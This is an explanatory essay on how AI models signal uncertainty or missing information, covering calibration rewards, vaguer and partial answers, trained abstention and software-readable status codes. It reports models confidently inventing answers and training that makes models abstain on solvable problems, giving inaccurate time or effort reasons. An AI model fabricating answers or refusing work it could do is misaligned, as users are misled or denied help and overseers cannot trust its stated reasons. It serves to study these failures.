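The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

| Reply | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated at 0.9 | 1 − 0.1² | 0.99 |
| Right, stated at 0.5 | 1 − 0.5² | 0.75 |
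| No answer, stated at 0 | 0 − 0² | 0 |
| Wrong, stated at 0.5 | 0 − 0.5² | −0.25 |
| Wrong, stated at 0.9 | 0 − 0.9² | −0.81 |

A model that is right half the time earns 0.09 on average if it always states 0.9 confidence, and 0.25 if it always states 0.5. In general, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right does best by stating *p*, and then earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

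Both terms are necessary. A reward based on the Brier score alone would give full marks to a model that wrote nonsense and stated zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, would bring the problem back. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 the model would earn for nonsense at zero confidence.

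Because *p*² is positive for any answer with some chance of being right, RLCR always rewards answering over silence. Even a random birthday stated with 1/365 confidence earns slightly more than silence. In the case of the missing page, RLCR can therefore teach a model to state low confidence in an invented cap, but it provides no incentive to stop inventing one.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on a problem quite close to the clerk's. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts, and they cut the ten to eight. A third of the questions kept both relevant paragraphs, a third lost one, and a third lost both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 of these questions and also tested it on six other sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

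| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model became far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Its calibration also improved on unfamiliar questions, but the average gap of 21 percentage points was still large. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

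Even a calibration error of 0.03 has limited use for the clerk, who would know roughly how many answers to distrust but would still often distrust the wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer to the questions it was trained for, the RLCR model assigned higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time. The model rewarded only for correctness did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Larger current models may do better, and the comparison between rewards is probably more informative than the absolute figures.

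### Answers that are less precise

A model can also express doubt by giving a less specific answer. A model that isn't sure whether someone was born in 1843 or 1847 can answer "the 1840s", which is true either way. "Probably 1847" is worse in one respect, because the reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the year, the decade or the whole account.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models to do this. They asked each model for the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 prominent people, repeating each question 20 times. The training answer was the most precise value that at least 16 replies shared. If the replies disagreed about the year but 16 of them fell in the 1840s, the training answer was "the 1840s". If at least 16 replies didn't share any value, it was "I don't know". The researchers never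 checked these answers against the truth, because they wanted to teach each model to report what it consistently produced. They added a few dozen questions on other subjects, for which the training answer was the most precise correct answer that the model could reliably pick out from 20 false ones.

A wrong answer scored −1 and no answer scored 0. A correct answer scored more the narrower its date range, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a thousand years to 1 for a single day. A decade narrows a thousand years by a factor of 100, and a day narrows them by a factor of 365,000, so a correct decade scores log 100 / log 365,000, or 0.36. These scores also determine how likely an answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving.

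| Correct answer | Score | Beats silence if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A vague answer has to be safer than a precise one, because it gives the reader less in return for the risk. These were the average scores on people whom the models had not seen in this training:

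| Model | Dates, before | Dates, after | Places, before | Places, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.19 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The three smaller models clearly improved. Their wrong answers already contained much of the information they needed. Simply shortening Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. For Gemma, the largest model, the same change gave a score of 0.30 on dates, nearly twice the score after training, although Ellinger and Groh chose the year as the cut-off because it did best on the test itself.

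The gains also depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. If wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, the training lowers all four models' scores on places. Someone who thinks a false birthplace is no worse than a blank would prefer the original models.

The training did the most damage where it taught a model to answer instead of abstaining. On questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, which the training had not covered, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. Yet the original Gemma gave the better reply in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the trained version had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Agreement among replies isn't evidence of truth. All 20 of Gemma's replies gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, as did the trained model, but he was born in 1893.

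With the contract, too, a model that has never seen the cap might give the same round number 16 times out of 20. A vague answer would help the clerk only if it were based on facts. For example, if the company never signs a cap below $50,000 and this year's payments come to $4,000, "at least $50,000" is precise enough.

### Answering the part that is known

A partial answer states what the assistant has established and what is missing. The assistant could reply: "With this invoice, payments for the year come to $48,200. The cap is in the schedule on page 7, which did not load. The invoice is within the cap if the cap is at least $48,200." A clerk who remembers that the cap is around $60,000 can now finish the job without page 7.

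OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, includes an example of this form. A developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant says it can't answer in miles and gives the distance as about 150 million kilometres. OpenAI rejects a bare refusal as unhelpful. It also rejects a reply that gives the kilometres without mentioning miles, because that misleads the user. In this example an instruction, rather than missing evidence, prevents a full answer, but the same form suits both cases.

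Partial answers are the strongest version of the case against a separate state, because they keep everything useful in an inconclusive output and add the work already done. But sometimes there is no partial answer to report, as when the household robot has never visited the bathroom and is asked whether the floor there is wet. A clerk who skims may also take the $48,200 for the whole answer, so the output needs to show prominently that it is incomplete.

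### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The RLCR rewards follow the same order, with zero for no answer.

The ranking is sensible, but it isn't enough to determine when a model should guess, because the model can't predict with certainty whether its hedged answer will be right. If a hedged right answer earns 1 point and a hedged wrong one loses 1 point, the model should guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a hedged wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Both scales are consistent with the ranking, so somebody still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

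In the 2025 version, OpenAI also asks for a straightforward answer, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The company revised the document on August 18, 2026. OpenAI says the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judging by its title, the new section covers stating what the assistant can't do, which a confidence percentage doesn't show.

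Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, a long description of the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, which it also uses in training. The document lists calibration among the components of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has, so a needless hedge is also a calibration failure. The document also rejects help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way".

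Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to fixed rules because of what rules may teach a model. They worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule requiring a disclaimer on every factual claim might teach the same lesson. Their approach is an aim, and Anthropic's testers still found Claude Opus 5 confidently stating answers it was unsure of.

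### How people react to expressed doubt

An honest statement of doubt helps only if people act on it. In the best-known experiment, reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine wrote "I'm not sure, but..." before an answer, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

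Expressing more doubt does not always make an AI system more helpful. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, divided 156 people into six groups that played a word-guessing game with an AI adviser. The adviser's language showed low, medium or high uncertainty. People whose adviser expressed medium uncertainty trusted it most, were most satisfied and played best.

Specific evidence seems to do more than tone to help people judge which answers to rely on. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system supplied sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. This is some reason to expect "page 7 did not load" to work better than "I'm not sure",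 because it gives the clerk a specific fact to check, but the experiment didn't test such messages.

People may stop noticing stated confidence. If the assistant adds "I'm not sure" to its answers to all ten of the clerk's contract questions, the clerk can't tell which three lack a page and would be right to ignore the warning. Short experiments can't show how quickly this happens over months at work. Defenders of stated confidence can reply that the problem is uniform hedging, and that a well-calibrated model would vary its confidence from one question to the next. That is fair, but the approach then depends on how well the model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, and the 69% figure for RLCR isn't reassuring.

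### When software reads the answer

A program may discard a caveat that a person might have noticed. If the assistant writes "probably yes" and the accounts form stores "yes", the payment system doesn't receive the "probably". Less precise answers are less affected, because "the 1840s" remains true after somebody deletes "probably". But a database that requires a full date might turn it into January 1, 1840.

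A number solves part of the problem. The form can store 0.6 next to "yes", and the company can release payments automatically only above, say, 0.95. This brings back the cut-off, but the company that bears the cost of a mistake now sets it, and can use different values for a $50 invoice and a $50,000 one. The weakness is again that the number may be unreliable. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that applying a cut-off to RLCR's confidence on mathematics problems did worse than training a model directly with a reward for abstaining.

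### What 60% doesn't tell the clerk

If a breach carries a $1,000 penalty and there is a 60% chance of being within the cap, paying today has an expected cost of $400 and waiting costs $100. Reloading page 7 takes almost no effort and is better than either, but someone given only the percentage wouldn't know to try it.

The assistant could give its reasons along with the number. RLCR models already do something like this, analyzing their uncertainty in writing before they state a confidence. Without that analysis, calibration error on the familiar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so a model that attributed its doubt to the wrong page would get the same reward as long as its 60% was accurate. Ensuring that the reasons are correct would require a separate reward or check.

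Many doubts, though, can't be settled by supplying a missing document. When a model can only partly recall a birthday and can't search for it, or a clerk asks whether next year's invoices will stay within the cap, there may be nothing for anyone to upload. The assistant's most useful response is then a calibrated estimate or a less precise answer. If it called the question inconclusive, the clerk would go looking for a document that doesn't exist.

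## The case for rewarding models that abstain

A model that states its confidence leaves the user to decide whether 60% is good enough. Developers can instead train the model to answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise reply "I don't know". RLCR, the calibration reward, does not teach this, because it rewards a wild guess slightly more than an abstention. To teach a model to abstain, the reward has to penalize wrong answers, and the size of the penalty determines how confident the model should be before it answers.

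### When a guess is worth making

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could either classify an input or reject it. Under this rule, a system should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, which depends on how serious an error would be.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, an answer earns on average:

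*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

The expected score for a guess, *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the threshold, *t*. With a penalty of 3 points, *t* is 0.75. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, as under plain accuracy scoring.

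The clerk's payment fits the same formula. Paying correctly saves the $100 late fee and paying wrongly loses $900 net, so *L* is 9 and the threshold is again 90%.

A developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, abstaining is again better than a guess with a 60% chance of being right, which earns 0.6 on average. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain.

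The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80%, but is right only 60% of the time, will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Rewarding abstention therefore still depends on calibration, although the estimate only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

### Stating the penalty in the question

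Exams for people often deduct marks for wrong answers, and test-takers are told this beforehand. Language model tests that deduct marks have traditionally not mentioned the penalty in the prompt, so the model could not adjust. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which put the scoring rule in the question. Adapting an existing benchmark requires only an extra line in each prompt, stating for example that "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit.

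They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from 2025. The credit for abstaining was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the credit rose. The researchers also repeated the test with their safeguard of answering twice and abstaining on disagreement. These are the scores at a penalty of 1, which equal the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

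| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and adding the safeguard helped further. The safeguard had looked harmful under plain accuracy, so a developer who switched to this scoring would have a reason to adopt the safeguard.

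The penalty alone provides much of that reason. At a penalty of 1, the safeguard also raised every model's score when the prompt didn't mention the rule, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule makes it possible to test whether one model can answer more readily when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when there is no penalty, but they used a different procedure in that condition, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

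At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The models became more cautious, but they still answered far too often. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, even though under the stated rule an answer with less than a 75% chance of being right would lose points on average.

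As Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a scoring rule outside a test. A clerk who asks whether an invoice is within the cap doesn't add that a mistake would cost nine times what a right answer saves. Even a model that adjusts perfectly to stated penalties therefore has to guess the penalty in ordinary use.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) apply the penalty during training in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the same quantity as *L*.

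The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each of five penalties. They trained each copy on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and then tested it on 2,538 others.

| λ | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
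| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A small penalty (λ = 1) reduces wrong answers by almost half and right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removes 19 points of right answers and only 2.5 points of wrong ones. This is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, because 2.5 × 10 is more than 19. For most homework, the lost right answers would far outweigh the avoided errors.

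Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the copies abstained on the right problems. The λ = 1 copy usually abstained on 154 problems. The copy trained without a penalty got only 34% of those right, compared with 88% overall, so the abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. The λ = 10 copy usually abstained on 878 problems, and the copy trained without a penalty got 75% of those right. These abstentions follow from Chow's rule, since 75% is below the threshold of 91%, but a user who minds errors less would regard many of them as false inconclusives.

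Rewarding abstention left many more questions unanswered where the model knew less. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on multiple-choice medical questions, half of which it got right when it always answered. At λ = 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. At λ = 10, it abstained on nearly all of them. That is reasonable for a model that knows little medicine and faces a 91% threshold, but a product that abstains so often would be hard to sell.

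The obvious alternative to Reinforced Hesitation is to train a model with RLCR and let it answer only when its stated confidence is above the threshold. With perfect calibration, the two methods would make the same decisions. At a penalty of 10, they had similar error rates (2.6% for RLCR and 2.8% for Reinforced Hesitation), but RLCR answered 43% of the problems correctly, compared with 63% for Reinforced Hesitation. Many of RLCR's correct answers were excluded because their stated confidence was below the 91% threshold. At a penalty of zero, RLCR did slightly better.

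A system can also use an abstention as a signal to ask another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the most cautious copy first and, whenever a copy abstained, passed the problem to the next most cautious. This got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the copy without a penalty got 91.1% right but used ten times as many queries. However, the last copy to be asked hardly ever abstains, so 10.0% of the problems got wrong answers. When the researchers left that copy out, wrong answers fell to 6.9% and right answers to 88.5%, while 4.6% of the problems went unanswered.

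### How a model can learn to give up

In an earlier experiment with logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B learned to abstain on everything when trained with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers. The penalty didn't justify this, because answering still scores better on average than abstaining when the model is more than 95% likely to be right, and a copy trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. Under the penalty of 20, that copy would have scored 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with zero for abstaining on everything.

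Arora and colleagues suggest how training can get stuck like this. Their method, GracefulRL, classifies each attempt at a task as a success, fallback or error, which earn 1, *c* and 0 points respectively. The fallback reward *c* lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to the threshold *t*. The fallback depends on the task. For a mathematics problem it is "I don't know", but an agent might undo its changes to a database or hand the task to another model.

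The standard way to train on these rewards is a policy gradient. The model generates many responses, and each update makes those with higher rewards more likely. Suppose the model starts out solving 20% of the tasks and a fallback earns 0.4. An attempt earns 0.2 on average, so the updates favour the fallback. The model might have learned to solve 70% with practice, but it now attempts fewer and fewer tasks. Once it falls back 999 times in 1,000, it has only one attempt in 1,000 to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the average update shrinks along with the probability of the other outcomes, so training does almost nothing to correct a model that nearly always falls back.

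In one experiment, a small network navigated a maze where a safe square was easy to reach and the goal was hard to reach. When the fallback reward for reaching the safe square was 0.1, the network stopped using that square and made many errors. At 0.2, roughly its initial success rate, it kept some successes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and every higher value tested, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time. The useful range was so narrow that a developer would have to search for it again for each model and task.

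GracefulRL keeps the same order of preference but maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(probability of no error)

The logarithm makes rare successes valuable. Doubling the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.001 to the average reward, but it adds 0.69 to the logarithm, as much as doubling the chance from 40% to 80%. A model that almost always falls back therefore still has a strong incentive to solve the task.

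This slightly changes Chow's rule. If the model would get a question right with probability *p*, the formula's value is highest when the model always answers at *p* = *c* or above. Below *c*, it should answer a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would never answer. With *c* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.6, the model should answer half the time. The method accepts some answers with *p* below *c* so that the model continues to get practice.

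Arora and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen3-4B-Base, another small model, with five levels of caution stated in words. The boldest instruction was to attempt an answer even when unsure, and the most careful, with *c* at 0.8, was to "avoid guessing". On AIME, an American mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1% under the boldest instruction to 8.9% under the most careful, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

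The loss is small because most of the bold setting's answers were wrong, and withholding a wrong answer loses no solutions. Its error rate was 79.1%, so it can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems. The careful setting left at least 73% of the problems unanswered, and at most two-thirds of the answers it did give were right. That is still a large improvement for anyone who has to check the answers.

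A single model covered this range. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on all their penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. The two experiments used different models, problems and wording, so the new formula may not fully explain the difference.

In one case, rewarding caution even raised the success rate. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, Arora and colleagues counted surviving without finishing the board as a fallback. With the reward for surviving, *c*, set to 0.5, a trained model finished 77.4% of the boards and hit a mine or made an invalid move on 6.0%. With no reward for surviving, it finished 67.4% and failed on 17.0%. They suggest that safe play leads to boards that are easier to finish. A model trained with the policy gradient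 and the same fallback reward finished no boards.

### How far a prompt can go

Training a model to abstain requires access to the model and a supply of questions with known answers. Most developers would prefer to add a sentence to the prompt if that worked as well, but results differ across the studies on whether it does.

Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty. In one reply, DeepSeek-V3 called a question ambiguous, mentioned the penalty, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong figure.

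The models got 85% to 96% of the arithmetic right, so they were correct to answer nearly everything at the two lower penalties. Their behavior is harder to justify on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where they got between 6% and 36% wrong and never abstained in about 70,000 replies. On GPQA, a much harder set of graduate science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of the questions with no penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100.

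*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, lists five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announces payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, the prompt reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%.

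To find out what the model had withheld, the researchers asked it for its best guess after each abstention. Under the prompt, the model had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. For GPT-5 mini, applying a cut-off to its stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt at the same coverage, but the full prompt worked better for the other two models in the main test.

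Zong and colleagues then changed one payoff at a time, apparently without the five principles. With the original payoffs, 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left that share at about 42%, although the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the share to 29%. At that payoff the model should never answer, since a right answer earns only 1 point, yet it still gave two-thirds as many right answers as it had with the original payoffs. GPT-5 mini seems to react to how attractive abstaining sounds, without working out what the payoffs imply.

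This might explain why the two studies disagree, since Mohamadi and colleagues offered no positive reward for abstaining. But Kalai and colleagues compared the two ways of stating their rule in a small side test and found similar performance. Question difficulty and model age probably matter more. Models in the study by Mohamadi and colleagues also abstained most on hard questions, and most models in the other two studies were newer.

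In all three studies, models answered more often than the stated payoffs justified. Under the *I-CALM* prompt, GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64% of the time on average, but the prompt's payoffs made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 70%. A prompt can reduce wrong answers, but it can't reliably make a model apply a chosen threshold.

Vague permission to abstain has an even less predictable effect. When Zong and colleagues simply asked models to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%. A developer who adds such an instruction to a product has to measure its effect again whenever the model changes.

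### Training on a single question

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found a way to make the effect of a prompt permanent using only one arithmetic problem, about a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the rate after the 16th minute but not the rate before it, so the cost of the call can't be calculated.

One copy of the model received only the problem. A second, frozen copy also received an instruction to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise abstain. The first copy wrote 32 solutions. At each word or word fragment, the training moved the first copy's probabilities for what should come next towards the second copy's. After ten updates, the first copy tended to behave as if it had received the instruction. The training used no rewards, and nobody had to label the problem as unanswerable.

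The researchers then tested it without the instruction on 744 answerable and unanswerable questions. They counted a reply as correct if it gave the right answer to an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one.

| Model | Before training | Instruction in the prompt | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
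| Qwen3-4B | 66.9% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 83.9% | 84.7% | 87.4% |

For the 4B model, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%. Correct answers to answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%, and the model wrongly abstained on 3% of them. The smallest model ended up doing worse than with the plain instruction. It had reached 80.4% after four updates but then began abstaining too often, so a developer would need to know when to stop training.

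The missing rate was essential. When Li and Gu restored it to the problem and repeated the training, the 4B model scored 66.1%, no better than before. The comparison with the larger set also favored the single problem, because the model attempted that problem 320 times and each of the 1,120 problems in the larger set only once.

Only some unanswerable problems raise the score. Li and Gu tried six others, which they chose by how much the two copies disagreed at the start. Four raised the score to between 82% and 84%, and the two with the least disagreement barely changed it. The payphone problem ranked 541st of 599 on this measure yet gave the best result, so ranking problems this way helps to avoid useless examples but wouldn't have found the best one.

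Training on one problem can be enough because the model can already identify missing information. When Qwen3-4B's written reasoning identifies a missing fact, the model still invents an answer more than 40% of the time. The training mainly teaches it to abstain when it identifies a gap. The effect also carried over to history and graduate science, which is encouraging after GPT-5's small gain on AbstentionBench. The evidence that it carries over to other kinds of gap is weaker, because most of the test questions in those subjects also lacked necessary context.

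### Two situations behind one reply

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that training can teach a model to reply "I don't know" both to questions nobody can answer, such as the cost of the payphone call, and to questions a better mathematician would solve, such as AIME problems. A clerk who gets that reply can't tell whether to reload page 7 or ask a colleague about a formula the model can't handle.

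Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, which sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. They acknowledge that their training also leads the model to abstain on problems that are answerable but too hard for it to solve. This happens because, if none of the model's attempts at a question succeeds, the formula's first term has nothing to reinforce, and the update favours the fallback whether the question is difficult or impossible.

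In a study by Mohamadi and colleagues, the reasoning before an abstention did little to show whether abstaining had prevented an error or abandoned a puzzle that a less cautious copy of the model often solved. They read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles that all had solutions. In 59% of them the stated reason was time or effort, for instance that the puzzle was taking too long. In 23% it was that the puzzle was too hard, in 14% that the model had run into a contradiction, and in 5% the number of cases to check. The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in the training made these explanations accurate.

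Software that treats every "I don't know" alike can do harm. On the same puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 copy again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Retrying is a sensible use of spare computing time when a puzzle has a solution. With page 7 missing, however, it would give the assistant up to 64 chances to invent a cap, and the procedure would accept the first one.

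Mohamadi and colleagues point to Abstain-R1, a method that Zhai, Liang and Kang published in 2026, which rewards a model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and also for a checkable statement of what is missing. This comes close to rewarding an inconclusive output. The method requires training questions whose missing information is already known. These are easy to make by deleting a page from a contract, but much harder to collect from the questions that clerks really ask.

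## The case for a separate status that software can read

A clerk who reads that page 7 did not load knows what to do, but a payment program can't easily determine from the same sentence whether to resend the request, ask someone, wait, pass the case on or give up. One option is for the AI system to report how a request ended in a status field, separate from the text, with a fixed set of values.

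| What happened to the invoice request | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The request timed out | Retry |
| Page 7 did not load | Ask the clerk for it |
| The finance system has not yet returned today's payments | Wait |
| Two undated documents give different caps | Escalate to the contract manager |
| The clerk is not cleared for this supplier | Stop |

Detecting inconclusive replies from their text is error-prone. A search for phrases such as "not settled yet" fails when the assistant writes "I couldn't confirm the amount" instead, and a second model that interprets the replies can make mistakes.

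### Precedents in logic and databases

Logic solvers already return a separate status for inconclusive results. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and engineers use it to find bugs in software and chips. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for these programs, the solver returns "sat" if such values exist, "unsat" if they don't, and "unknown" if it can't determine which. The calling program can then request a standard reason, such as "memout", which means the solver ran out of memory and might succeed with more, or "incomplete", which means its method can't settle the problem even with more memory.

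A solver's "unknown" is narrower than "inconclusive" because the solver returns it only when it can't complete its own work. Suppose the clerk's payments total $48,200 and the solver has no information about the cap. It returns "sat" when asked whether the total could be within the cap, since the cap could be $60,000, and "sat" again when asked whether the total could be over it, since the cap could be $40,000. These two definite results together show that the facts don't settle the question. The calling program can therefore distinguish a lack of facts from a lack of computing power, which it can't do with a model's "I don't know".

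Databases have a similar problem with empty fields. Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database, argued in 1986 that a value can be missing either because it exists but nobody recorded it, or because it does not apply. A contract's "cap" field might be empty because nobody typed in the amount, or because the contract has no cap. Somebody should look for the amount in the first case, but there is nothing to find in the second.

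SQL, the standard database language, uses a single marker, NULL, for both. It also treats the resulting uncertainty inconsistently. A search for contracts whose payments are within the cap leaves out every contract with an empty cap, as if the answer were no. But a rule that payments must not exceed the cap accepts those same contracts, because SQL rejects a record only when the rule is definitely false.

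### Anthropic's stop reasons

Developers connect their software to a model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving replies. When a request fails, Anthropic's API returns an HTTP error code, such as 429 for too many requests or 500 for a server error. When a request succeeds, the reply includes one of seven stop reasons. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists them and how to handle each one.

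| Stop reason | What happened | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| end_turn | The model finished its reply | Use the reply |
| max_tokens | The reply reached the developer's length limit | Raise the limit or continue |
| stop_sequence | The model wrote a phrase the developer had set as a stopping point | Check which phrase |
| tool_use | The model is calling a tool | Run the tool and return the result |
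| pause_turn | Tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, reached their limit of rounds | Send the reply back so the model can continue |
| refusal | The model declined | Read the details and try another model |
| model_context_window_exceeded | The text filled the model's working memory | Treat the reply as cut short |

None of these stop reasons indicates missing information. When the assistant writes that page 7 did not load, it has finished its reply, so the stop reason is normally "end_turn" and the recommended handling is to use the reply. A correct answer, an invented cap, and the empty reply that the model occasionally sends after a tool result all produce the same value.

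"pause_turn" is the closest value to an inconclusive status because it indicates that work is unfinished and how to resume it. But it depends on reaching a limit on tool rounds, 10 by default, so a model that searches nine times and then stops without an answer still ends its reply with "end_turn".

Refusals have their own stop reason, but not every refusal uses it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stop reason is "refusal" when a safety classifier, a separate program that checks the text, stops the reply. Some unacceptable requests fail an earlier check and return HTTP error 400. When the model itself declines, its refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a program that relies on the stop reason would miss the assistant's statement that the clerk lacks clearance.

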